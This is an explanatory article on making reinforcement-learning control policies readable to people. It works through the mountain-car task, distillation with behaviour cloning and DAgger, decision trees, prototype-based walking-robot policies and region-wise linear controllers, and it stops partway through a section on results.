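# Making Reinforcement-Learning Control Policies Understandable to Humans

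## Control policies and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list uses ranging from robot control and simulated driving to managing type 1 diabetes. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation the controller can meet. For hard tasks, the policy is usually a neural network, which people cannot read.

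Several kinds of methods are designed to restate such a policy in a form people can follow, such as a few typical situations, a decision tree or a graph. The terms needed to judge these methods are easiest to learn on a very small task.

### The mountain car

In the *Mountain Car* problem, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. It must first back up the left slope to gain speed on the way down. Andrew Moore introduced the problem in his 1990 doctoral thesis, and most researchers now use the version in Gymnasium, a library of standard test tasks.

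The state is the information the controller receives at one moment, here the position x (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity v (between −0.07 and 0.07). The state space, the set of all possible states, is therefore a rectangle that can be drawn on paper. The action a is −1 (push left), 0 (no push) or +1 (push right). At each step the velocity changes by 0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x), and the position then changes by the new velocity. From rest at x = −0.5, one push to the right produces a velocity of about 0.0008, so the car barely moves. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity pulls two and a half times as hard as the engine pushes.

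Every step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches x = 0.5 or after 200 steps. The return is the episode's total reward, so a car that needs 150 steps gets a return of −150, and one that never arrives gets −200. In Gymnasium's variant *Mountain Car Continuous*, the force can be any number from −1 to 1, a difference that matters later for copying.

A parametric policy is a formula with adjustable numbers. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete one for the mountain car. It computes a score for each action and takes the highest:

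- left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5, with the car rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the engine pushes left. With the velocity reversed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. Calculating the scores for a few more states shows that the strategy is roughly to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, and to coast when it is going fast up the right-hand slope.

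Many training algorithms also learn a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If a critic gives −120 for pushing left in some state and −135 for pushing right, it estimates that pushing right would take 15 more steps.

### Why visible weights do not help

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on the same task. Its two inputs feed 24 hidden units, which feed 48 more, and three outputs estimate the critic's value for the three actions. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network has 1,419 adjustable numbers and performs 1,344 multiplications per decision. In 100 test episodes the car reached the flag every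 time, with an average return of −154.05.

Even in this toy network for a two-number state, hardly any of the 1,419 numbers means anything by itself, though all of them are open to inspection. A weight in the second layer multiplies a first-layer output that already combines position with velocity and is zero over part of the state space. The weight's effect on the final action depends on where the car is and on the outputs of the other units. Dahlin and colleagues remark that the role of a single node outside the first or last few layers is usually hard to explain, because each layer mixes the features of the one before.

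The task doesn't require a complex policy. A search over short formulas in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) found that setting the force equal to the velocity gets the car up the hill. That formula has a complexity score of 1, while a small network with two ten-unit layers would score 1,581 on the same scale. The network performed slightly better, with a penalty of 41.0 compared with a median of 41.8 for formulas of complexity 5 and above.

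That search trained a policy in readable form from the start. Distillation instead trains whatever network performs best, the teacher, and then fits a readable policy, the surrogate, to its actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works on directly readable policies and 34 on surrogates, though some of the 54 aimed for performance and produced readable policies as a by-product. Distillation is practical because it turns a reinforcement-learning problem into supervised learning, which fits known answers to known inputs and has had fast algorithms for decades.

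Rudin and colleagues prefer training an interpretable policy directly, because explanations made after the fact are often incorrect or incomplete. In 2021 they also wrote that they knew of no general method for making deep reinforcement learning both transparent and effective. Their objection to after-the-fact explanations is strongest when the network still chooses the actions and the surrogate only explains them, since the explanation is false wherever the two disagree. If the surrogate replaces the network, a disagreement misleads nobody and matters only if it lowers the return.

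### Copying a teacher, and how errors compound

The simplest way to distil is behaviour cloning. The teacher runs for many episodes, and the surrogate is fitted to the recorded pairs of states and teacher actions. Dahlin and colleagues did this with 1,500 episodes, balanced the data so that each action appeared equally often, and fitted decision trees to the resulting 167,085 pairs. Trees of seven or more levels matched the network's return or slightly beat it, and the seven-level tree needed 330 numbers.

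A known weakness of cloning is that errors can compound. If the surrogate turns back too early on the left slope, the car reaches the right-hand hill more slowly than it ever did under the teacher. The recorded data contain no example of that state, so the surrogate's action there is a guess. A bad guess takes the car even further from the recorded states, and the run can fail even though the surrogate was nearly perfect on the teacher's own states.

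*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a surrogate can perform than its teacher. Suppose the surrogate errs in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, and an episode has T steps with a loss of at most 1 each. A first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, so the extra loss can grow with T², up to a proven limit of T²ε. For 200 steps and one error per thousand states, that limit is 40 steps. If each error affected only one step, the loss would be 0.2 steps.

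Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows:

1. The teacher drives, and the algorithm fits a surrogate to its actions, as in cloning.
2. The surrogate drives, mistakes included.
3. The teacher labels every state the surrogate visited with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new surrogate to the whole collection.
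5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the surrogate that does best in validation is the result.

Labelling is tedious for a human teacher, but a trained network can label any state with very little computation, so the method suits distillation well. The guarantee also improves, to uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures error on the states that surrogates visit and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

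Later theory shows that the compounding of errors can be worse for some tasks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that it appears fairly mild when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, but can be exponential when actions are continuous, and that no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this. A theorem in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a possible growth of 2^H over H steps. The three-action mountain car is therefore easier to clone than a robot with continuous joint forces. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that DAgger remains a standard remedy in robotics.

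The most informative experiment for readable surrogates is probably in *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), which copied teachers on three simulated walking and running tasks and varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. Cloning got much worse as episodes grew longer, and DAgger less so. Earlier studies had found little such effect on similar tasks, using students that could represent their teacher exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that the student's inability to match the teacher, more than any shortage of data, makes errors compound. Their students were networks that saw less than the teacher did. A twenty-leaf tree falls short of its teacher because it is deliberately kept small, but it probably has the same problem. Kohler and colleagues, who copied networks into small readable policies, found DAgger clearly better than cloning on simple control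 tasks and simulated robots. They also tested Q-DAgger, a variant that uses the critic to give more weight to states where the worst action would do a lot of harm.

### Centres, clusters and trees

Most readable policies rest on some way of dividing up the state space. The simplest is nearest-centre assignment, which stores a few centres, gives each one an action, and in any new state takes the action of the nearest centre. For example, centre A, at x = −0.9 and v = 0, might have the action "push right", and centre B, at x = −0.5 and v = −0.03, the action "push left". If the car is at x = −0.72 with v = −0.02, it is 0.18 from A and 0.22 from B in raw units, so it pushes right. However, position spans 1.8 units and velocity only 0.14, so velocity barely affects the raw distance. Dividing each variable by its span changes the distances to 0.17 and 0.14, and the car pushes left. The choice of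 scale is therefore part of the policy, and this problem gets worse as the number of dimensions rises.

K-means clustering groups data around k centres. The user picks k and the centres' starting positions. The algorithm assigns every recorded state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until no state changes centres. For example, suppose the recorded velocities are −0.04, −0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, and the two centres start at −0.04 and −0.03. At first only −0.04 belongs to the left centre, and the right centre moves to the average of the other four, 0.015. Now −0.03 is closer to the left centre and switches. The centres move to −0.035 and 0.03, and the algorithm stops because nothing else switches, leaving one cluster of leftward velocities and one of rightward velocities. Different starting positions can produce different clusters. More important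 for policies, the calculation uses neither actions nor rewards, so a cluster may well contain states that call for opposite pushes.

A decision tree divides the space using yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree for the car might first test whether v is below 0. If it isn't, the car pushes right. If it is, the tree tests whether x is below −1.0, and the car pushes right if so and left otherwise. At x = −0.72 and v = −0.02, v is below 0 but x is not below −1.0, so the car pushes left. Each question compares one number with a threshold, so the regions have edges parallel to the axes, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out. A slanted boundary, such as the linear policy's, has to be approximated by a staircase, which takes many questions. In a tree for balancing a pole on a cart, from *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the top questions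 split the track at −0.897 and 0.912 into left, middle and right regions, each with its own subtree.

Tree-fitting algorithms commonly choose the question that most reduces impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. Ten recorded states, half labeled "left" and half "right", have an impurity of 0.5. If a question about velocity splits them into two groups of five, each with a four-to-one majority, the impurity falls to 0.32. If a question about position splits them into two groups with three-to-two majorities, it falls only to 0.48. The algorithm therefore chooses the velocity question, then repeats the procedure within each group.

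### What counts as understanding

Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the teacher. It depends on which states are counted. Dahlin and colleagues used a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, which gives equal weight to states the car never enters. Counting only states from the teacher's own episodes leaves out those the surrogate reaches when it strays from the teacher's path. Fidelity also does not determine performance. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) report mountain-car rules that differ from their network in about 8.1% of states and still reach the goal in 99.8% of episodes.

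A faithful copy can be as unreadable as the original, so readability needs its own measure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. He distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed to compute a single output. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, but choosing an action takes only ten, so each decision is easy to follow even though the whole tree is almost impossible to hold in mind. For the linear policy, the two senses coincide because every decision uses all nine numbers. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. The parts must also mean something to the reader, as a threshold on velocity does and a threshold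 on the brightness of one pixel in a camera image mostly does not.

It also matters whether one wants to explain a single action or a whole policy. The tree shows that the car pushed left at a given moment because it was rolling left and was not yet far up the slope. That explanation may be true without telling the listener what the car does elsewhere in the state space. Saulières counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. A readable policy can explain single actions too, which is part of its appeal.

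Researchers use quite different tests of whether people understand a policy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, favour tasks with a right answer. Participants predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change in the state for the action to change. Action predictions are easy to score, but someone guessing among three actions is right a third of the time, and predicting single steps correctly shows little about whether a person understands a plan hundreds of steps long. Response times are easy to collect but very noisy. *ReShap* (2026) describes an action-prediction task in which 50 people saw a decision tree alongside states from the game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action the tree gave. Because they could see the tree, their accuracy measures how well they could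 follow it, which is Lipton's second sense, and shows little about whether they understood the strategy.

The common alternative is to ask people for ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated how far they agreed that the explanations helped them understand the agents, satisfied them and contained enough information. They rated explanations of particular game states above a graph of the whole strategy on all three. Such scores record opinions, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that they shift with the wording of the questions and the makeup of the group. A high trust rating is also a good result only when the policy deserves trust. As Rudin and colleagues argue, a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and if the policy is bad, they should distrust it.

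The easiest tests to run involve no people. Researchers count nodes or parameters, or measure a program's size and running time, and assume that smaller means clearer. This ease may be why such tests are so common. Of the 238 works squarely within the field that Saulières reviewed, 55 included a user study.

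## A walking robot controlled by ten example states

Nearest-centre assignment can control simulated walking robots, not only a car in a valley. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) trained policies for these robots that consist of a short list of example states, or prototypes, each with an action attached. In code, each line of such a policy has the form "if the state is close to prototype k, do action k". They compare it to a published solution for the Rubik's cube, in which a stuck player finds the listed position that matches the cube and makes the move given there.

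One of the robots, the four-legged Ant, learned to walk with ten prototypes. The Ant's state is a list of 28 numbers, so nobody can draw its state space. But a single state describes the robot in a particular pose, which a person can look at in a picture, and the readability of the whole method depends on this.

Only the policy has this form. During training, a neural network still estimates how much return the robot can expect from each state, but the finished controller doesn't use this network.

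### From distances to an action

A rule that always took the nearest prototype's action would switch abruptly at the border between two prototypes, and it would be hard to train. Akrour and colleagues therefore let every prototype influence the action everywhere, by an amount that shrinks with distance. For a state s and prototypes s₁ to s_K, the policy computes:

- closeness: φ_k(s) = exp(−τ‖s − s_k‖²)
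- influence: w_k(s) = c_k · φ_k(s)
- membership: ψ_k(s) = w_k(s) / (w₁(s) + … + w_K(s) + 1)
- action: a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean M·ψ(s) and covariance Σ

Here ‖s − s_k‖ is the straight-line distance. Closeness is 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the constant τ. Each prototype has a weight c_k, and a larger weight extends its influence over more of the state space. M is a table with one action per prototype, and M·ψ(s) adds these actions in proportion to the prototypes' memberships. The Gaussian adds random variation, which the robot needs to try new actions during training.

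The extra 1 in the denominator is the constant weight of a default action, whose value is zero for every motor. It reduces the prototypes' share of the mean and so pulls the action toward zero. Far from all the prototypes, every w_k is close to zero, so the default action dominates. Without the extra 1, the policy would be dividing one tiny number by another in these states, and a small change in the state could change the action sharply. An observer can also treat a large share for the default action as a warning that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

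Suppose the state is a single number, the prototypes are 0 and 2 with actions −1 and +1, τ is 1, and both weights are 3. At s = 0.5, the closeness values are exp(−0.25) = 0.779 and exp(−2.25) = 0.105. Multiplying by the weights gives influences of 2.336 and 0.316, and with the extra 1 the total is 3.652. The memberships are then about 0.64 and 0.09, the default action has the remaining 0.27, and the mean action is −0.64 + 0.09 = −0.55. The same calculation for other states gives:

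| State | Membership of prototype 0 | Membership of prototype 2 | Default share | Mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The "if close, do action k" reading is a simplification. Even when the state is exactly prototype 0, the mean action is −0.73 rather than −1, because the default action still has a quarter of the total weight. (With weights of 30 it would be −0.93.) At s = 1 the two prototypes cancel out, and the policy takes an action that isn't in its list. A prototype's action therefore shows in which direction that prototype pulls the robot, but only roughly what the robot will do.

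No one could comfortably work out the Ant's actions by hand. Each decision requires ten distances over 28 numbers each, ten exponentials, and a weighted sum of ten actions, each with a command for each of eight motors. The policy is barely simulatable in Lipton's sense, meaning that a person can follow the calculation, so the case for calling it readable depends on the pictures.

### Why the prototypes must be states the robot has visited

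Most training algorithms would treat the prototypes like any other adjustable numbers and move them by gradient, meaning in small steps in whichever direction improves the return. The trouble is that most lists of 28 numbers don't describe a pose the Ant could ever be in. Nothing in the gradient stops a prototype from drifting to a point where one leg passes through another. Akrour and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose states are camera images. Gradient steps would turn its prototypes into patterns of pixels that nobody recognises, while prototypes picked from recorded images would show real traffic situations in which the car takes a particular action. (They did not test images, for which straight-line distance may be a poor measure of likeness.)

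They therefore allow the algorithm to replace a prototype only with another visited state. This makes training harder, because the number of possible sets of prototypes is enormous and the algorithm can't use gradients to choose between them. Instead, it alternates between random search for the prototypes and gradient steps for everything else.

At the start, the first state the robot visits is the only active prototype. After the first batch of runs, the algorithm fills the other places with the states where the robot's action had the highest advantage, which is the estimated return of that action minus the policy's average return from the same state. These prototypes start with a weight of zero and have no effect until training raises it. Each round then goes as follows:

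1. The robot runs with the current policy, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action it took.
2. In odd-numbered rounds, gradient steps adjust the actions M, the weights c and the covariance Σ to favour actions with a high advantage.
3. In even-numbered rounds, the algorithm looks for better prototypes. It draws some to remove, preferring those with little influence, and draws the same number of visited states to replace them, preferring those far from all current prototypes.
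4. It generates many such swaps, rejects any that would change the policy too much, and keeps the one with the best spread. It begins by trying to swap all K prototypes at once, and halves the number whenever it finds no improvement.
5. It tries to delete each remaining prototype by setting its weight to zero, and accepts the deletion if the policy changes little enough.
6. Gradient steps adjust M and Σ to the new set. If the set has not changed, they adjust the weights as well.

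The spread objective in step 4 compares each visited state's closeness to its nearest prototype with its average closeness to the nearest three:

spread = average over visited states of [ φ₍₁₎ − (φ₍₁₎ + φ₍₂₎ + φ₍₃₎) / 3 ]

where φ₍₁₎ is the highest closeness value, φ₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. A state with values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.5. A state with three prototypes at 0.8 scores 0, and so does a state that is far from everything. The objective is therefore highest when each visited state has exactly one prototype nearby, which also suits a reader who wants to know which prototype is in charge.

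Akrour and colleagues chose this objective after trying others. Choosing prototypes to raise the advantage directly worked less well. Choosing them to keep the default action's share low made several prototypes bunch together, possibly around the most frequently visited states, where one prototype with a larger weight would have been enough. The spread score they kept uses no rewards, much like k-means. Rewards shape the policy mainly through the gradient steps, which fit actions and weights to the prototypes the search has found.

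The limit on policy change applies to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the visited states. For one motor with a constant standard deviation σ, the divergence equals the squared change in the mean action divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.5, a swap that moves the mean from −0.55 to −0.45 gives a divergence of 0.02, and one that moves it to +0.30 gives 1.45. The limit is necessary because the advantage estimates come from runs of the old policy and are unreliable for a very different one.

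When a gradient step exceeds the limit, the algorithm mixes the new parameters with the old until the policy is back within the limit. This mixing doesn't work for the weights after a swap, because a weight that belonged to one state now belongs to another, so the algorithm leaves the weights for the next round. Another constraint keeps a minimum of randomness in the actions. It matters most at the start, when the policy has only one active prototype and can do very little.

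Tateo explains on the project page *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the work needed a computing cluster partly because of the non-differentiable search, and concludes that readable policies often require a more complicated algorithm and more computation.

### How well the robots walk

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with continuous actions. Four use walking robots in the PyBullet physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, the HalfCheetah (a flat runner with a front and a back leg) and the Ant. The other three are Pendulum, InvertedPendulum and BipedalWalker. The policies had 10, 20 or 40 prototypes on the PyBullet robots and 5, 10 or 20 on the other tasks, with 25 training runs for each setting. The researchers compared these policies with neural networks trained with PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that also restrict how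 much a policy changes at each step, and with a linear policy trained with TRPO. In the linear policy, each motor command is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state.

On the Ant, ten prototypes were enough for the algorithm to learn to walk consistently, and with 40 it clearly beat both networks. The ten-prototype policy has 378 adjustable numbers, while the network has 6,544. Each prototype has 37 of the 378 (28 for the state, eight for the action and one weight), and the other eight are the variances of the motors. A person can look at the poses described by 280 of these numbers, which leaves 98 to be read as numbers. Akrour and colleagues compare this with an earlier method of the same general type, which used more than 3,000 centres for a double pendulum whose state has four numbers.

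But the small parameter count is less remarkable than it looks, because the networks had a default size that nobody had tried to reduce. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) later trained much smaller networks on similar robots in a different simulator, MuJoCo. On the Ant, a network with 720 parameters scored 4,163 on average, compared with 5,255 for one with 77,072. On the Hopper, a network with 186 parameters did about as well as the large one. These small networks are hardly easier to read than big ones, so if the prototype policy is readable, the reason is its form rather than its size.

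Results on the other robots were more mixed. The Hopper needed 20 prototypes to compete with the networks. The HalfCheetah needed 40 to slightly outperform PPO and come close to TRPO. Even with 40, the Walker2D learned only to keep its balance, not to walk. Akrour and colleagues offer no explanation for this, but they doubt that the number of dimensions is the cause, because the Ant has more and the HalfCheetah only slightly fewer.

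The method beat PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO on two when it used the largest number of prototypes for each task. It lost to both on all seven when it used the smallest number. The linear policy did much worse than the method, even when the method used five prototypes on the smaller tasks. The abstract's description of the method as matching neural networks is fair for the large policies, but Akrour and colleagues found the small ones much easier to inspect and based their interpretation on policies with ten prototypes. They acknowledge losing "a bit of performance" in exchange for readability. This seems a good trade-off for the Ant, since a robot with ten prototypes does walk. The results are less encouraging for anyone who needs the best available controller and also wants to read it.

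### Reading a gait

To find out what the prototypes do, Akrour and colleagues first plotted each one's activation while the robot moved. Typically, fewer than half of the prototypes were very active. The Hopper relied on three of its ten prototypes and the HalfCheetah on four, and these became active one after another in a regular cycle. They then placed the simulated robot in a prototype's state, applied that prototype's action for five time steps, and watched the animation.

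For the Hopper, they describe three phases:

- Prototype 0 pushes the robot off the ground in a short burst.
- Prototype 9 then rotates the ankle so that the foot is parallel to the floor.
- Prototype 4 handles the landing, and is active the longest because the robot spends most of its time in the air.

The HalfCheetah pushes off with its leftmost leg in prototype 9 and its rightmost leg in prototype 0. In prototype 4, it then extends the rightmost leg for landing, and shortly afterwards it extends the leftmost leg in prototype 2.

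These descriptions are clear and plausible, and a list of 6,544 network weights provides no comparable explanation. But it is unclear how much of the understanding comes from the prototypes, since anyone who watches a video of a hopping robot can see that it pushes off, flies and lands, whatever controls it. The prototypes add something if they let a reader predict what the video doesn't show, such as how the robot will react to a shove or what will happen if prototype 9 is removed, but the paper reports no such predictions.

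Only the method's designers interpreted the policies. They also chose which prototypes to show, picking those with high activation or little overlap with others and leaving out the rest as redundant. The animations show each prototype's own action, but the working policy always blends that action with those of the other prototypes and the default. The difference is small when one prototype dominates. The activation plots suggest that this is often the case, but they don't measure how far the blended action is from the animated one.

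The best evidence for the readability claim is probably the comparison with gradient-trained prototypes. Akrour and colleagues kept the policy's formula and used PPO and TRPO to adjust the prototypes like any other parameter, with 24 runs on each of the four PyBullet robots. Without the constraint on randomness, no run produced a successful gait, although PPO's average score on the HalfCheetah exceeded the original method's. With the constraint, at least one of the two algorithms beat the original method on every robot. Restricting prototypes to visited states therefore reduces performance, as does keeping their number small.

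The gradient-trained prototypes were much harder to interpret. Several of the HalfCheetah's showed the robot colliding with itself or in an unnatural orientation, which means they were no longer real states. In the videos, the individual prototypes had so little to do with the robot's movement that Akrour and colleagues couldn't break the gait down into phases. The same people, using the same tools, could interpret one set of prototypes but not the other, so knowing what hopping or running looks like doesn't fully explain their success. However, they knew which set was which and had designed the method they were hoping to justify.

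In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) start with a trained network and look for one prototype per type of action. They train an artificial point for each type by gradient, then replace it with the nearest state from the agent's recorded runs, which avoids the random search and still produces real states. A new policy that chooses actions by comparing the current state with these prototypes performed about as well as the original network on all six tasks (312.10 against 312.32 on *BipedalWalker*, for example). On that task, prototypes that an earlier method learned together with the policy reached only 197.85, and k-means centres −105.68. The new policy compares states using the network's internal description of them, so a person can see the prototypes but cannot check why two states count as similar.

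In their user study, two groups of 25 people saw situations from a car-racing game and rated how likely the car was to drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, while the other was told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. On ten ordinary stretches of track, the two groups gave similar ratings. On ten altered ones, with new road types and red obstacles that made the car fail, the group with prototypes recognised the danger better, and the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

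That is useful evidence that example states can help people anticipate failure. The prototypes may have helped mainly by showing what a normal road looks like to this car, so that participants noticed when a scene was different. A high default share gives much the same warning in the Ant's policy. Participants could notice the difference without understanding why the car steers left or right, and the study did not ask them to predict individual actions. It also did not compare prototypes with another kind of explanation. Participants also rated how well the prototypes represented each action, and slightly preferred those chosen by people, except for acceleration.

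### Training from scratch or copying

Vamshi and Yang needed an already trained network. Akrour and colleagues argue for training a readable policy from scratch, and give three reasons that apply more to control than to ordinary prediction. First, a simple policy can't copy a complex one perfectly, and its errors can compound with the square of the episode's length. Second, the copy ends up in different states from its teacher, so explaining the action in any one state is less informative. Third, a simple policy may need a different strategy. If ten prototypes are too few for running but enough for crawling, a copy of a running teacher will run badly, while a policy trained on the reward can learn to crawl.

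Errors do compound in practice. In *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024), a student network trained on its teacher's runs quickly matched the teacher on those runs but did much worse when it controlled the task itself. However, the quadratic growth in errors is a worst case for plain cloning, and DAgger reduces the problem. The worry about explanations also matters much less once the readable policy replaces the network.

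DAgger does not address the point about crawling, because a teacher that runs will supply a runner's actions however often it is queried. Song and colleagues found that errors seem to compound mainly when the student can't represent its teacher, which suggests that this matters in practice. One remedy is to let the student learn from both the reward and the teacher. *Proximal Policy Distillation* does this and reports better results than two methods that only copy the teacher, but its students are also networks, and larger ones did better.

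The advantages of copying are mostly practical. It doesn't need a special learning algorithm with random swaps and limits on policy change, and it can start from any trained agent that will supply an action for a given state. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), including Akrour, copied trained agents, many of them from a public collection, into small decision trees within a few minutes each on a single processor. The trees matched the original agents on the HalfCheetah and a swimming robot, but could not control the Hopper or the Walker2D. In a larger comparison that Kohler and colleagues, again including Akrour, published in 2025, readable copies also had mixed results. They nearly always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average performed worse on simulated robots.

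Training from scratch doesn't guarantee a good result either. Akrour and colleagues write that it puts the best policy of the chosen form "within reach of the learning algorithm", but their results show that the algorithm may still fail to find it. The trained Hopper relied on only three of its ten prototypes, so a policy that hops with about three prototypes probably exists. Yet when they started with so few, the robot learned at most to keep its balance. Apparently the algorithm needs extra prototypes to find a good policy, even if that policy hardly uses them.

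Copying from a trained teacher should help here. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) argues that distillation is generally most useful when the readable model is difficult to train directly. Copying into a prototype policy would be fairly easy because, once the prototypes and weights are fixed, the mean action depends linearly on the table M, so M can be fitted to the teacher's recorded actions by ordinary linear regression. The prototypes could be taken from the teacher's own runs, so that they are states it actually visited. None of the works discussed here trains the same prototype policy both directly and by copying on the same robot, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

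Vincze and colleagues accept the argument for training from scratch but give up prototypes. In SMoSE, a readable selector picks one of eight linear controllers at each step, and gradient steps train the selector and the controllers together, so there is no separate search. They report an average return of 4,224 on MuJoCo's version of Walker2D, against 775 for the policy with 40 prototypes. The gap is probably exaggerated, because they read the older scores off published graphs of results from PyBullet, where the robots are heavier and the tasks generally harder. Their table also lists exactly the same older score for Ant and HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying mistake. Still, their policy does walk, whereas the prototype policy only balanced. The reader gets a set of formulas instead of ten poses, and each formula applies in its own part of the state space.

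## Linear controllers on regions of the state space

SMoSE trains its selector and its linear controllers on the reward. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, build a policy of much the same shape by copying a trained network. Their method, Voronoi State Partitioning, places a number of points in the state space. Each point is a codeword, and its region consists of all the states that are closer to it than to any other codeword. (Geometers call such a region a Voronoi cell.) Every region has its own linear controller, or subpolicy. For a state of n numbers, s₁ to s_n, it computes the command for one motor as:

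a = w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n + b

To choose an action, the policy finds the nearest codeword and applies the formula for that codeword's region. This is nearest-centre assignment, except that each region has a formula instead of a fixed action.

A formula can cover much more of the state space than a fixed action. Suppose the right force rises evenly from −1 to 1 across part of the space. Staying within 0.1 of that force takes ten regions with fixed actions but only one with a linear formula. The reader can also work out the exact action from a single formula, because only one applies at a time. The Ant's policy blended its prototypes' actions, so no single prototype showed what the robot would do.

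The drawback of linear controllers is that the reader has to do arithmetic to work out the action. A picture of a prototype with its fixed action gives a rough idea of what the robot does in that pose, whereas a picture of a codeword shows only where a formula applies. The formulas also get longer as the number of state variables grows. For a robot with 24 state variables and four motors, a fixed action consists of four numbers, while a linear controller has 100.

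### Splitting regions where the copy is poor

Partitioning the state space began more than twenty years ago as a way to make learning feasible. *Adaptive Vector Quantization for Reinforcement Learning* (Lau, Mak and Lee, 2002) proposed dividing a continuous state space step by step, guided by current estimates of how good each action is. *Adaptive state space partitioning for reinforcement learning* (Lee and Lau, 2004) developed this into TD-AVQ, an algorithm that divides the space while it learns, and tested it on simulated robot motion planning. According to Deproost and colleagues, TD-AVQ created a new cell with its own action whenever the reward collected passed a threshold, kept new cells a minimum distance from existing ones, and merged neighbours whose action values were similar.

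The 2025 method keeps this cycle of splitting and merging, but it splits a region when the copy's actions differ too much from the teacher's. It starts with a single region, whose codeword is the first state the teacher visits, and then goes on as follows:

1. The teacher runs for one episode. For each state, the algorithm finds the nearest codeword and adds the state and the teacher's action to that region's data.
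2. Gradient steps fit each region's formula to its data by reducing the squared error.
3. Every 20 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, the algorithm goes through the latest episode in order. It keeps a running mean of the squared error, and restarts it whenever the episode crosses into another region. If the mean exceeds a threshold and the current state is far enough from the codeword, that state becomes a new codeword with a new, untrained formula.
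4. Every 100 episodes, the algorithm compares the formulas of neighbouring regions. If none of their weights or constants differ by more than a threshold, it deletes one of the two regions.
5. During the last fifth of the episodes, the regions stay as they are and only the formulas change, so that no region ends up with a formula that has hardly been trained.

After a split or merge, the algorithm also discards the data for neighboring regions, because some of those states may now belong to a different region. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two states' corresponding values.

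The error threshold in step 3 suits a policy that is simple in some places and complicated in others, because regions get smaller only where a single formula fits the teacher's behaviour poorly. But the teacher chooses the actions in every episode, so this is behaviour cloning, with the risk that errors compound.

### A good copy on one task and a worse one on the other

Deproost and colleagues tested the method on two tasks whose states have only two numbers, so the whole policy can be shown in one drawing. The teachers were networks trained with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions that also learns a critic.

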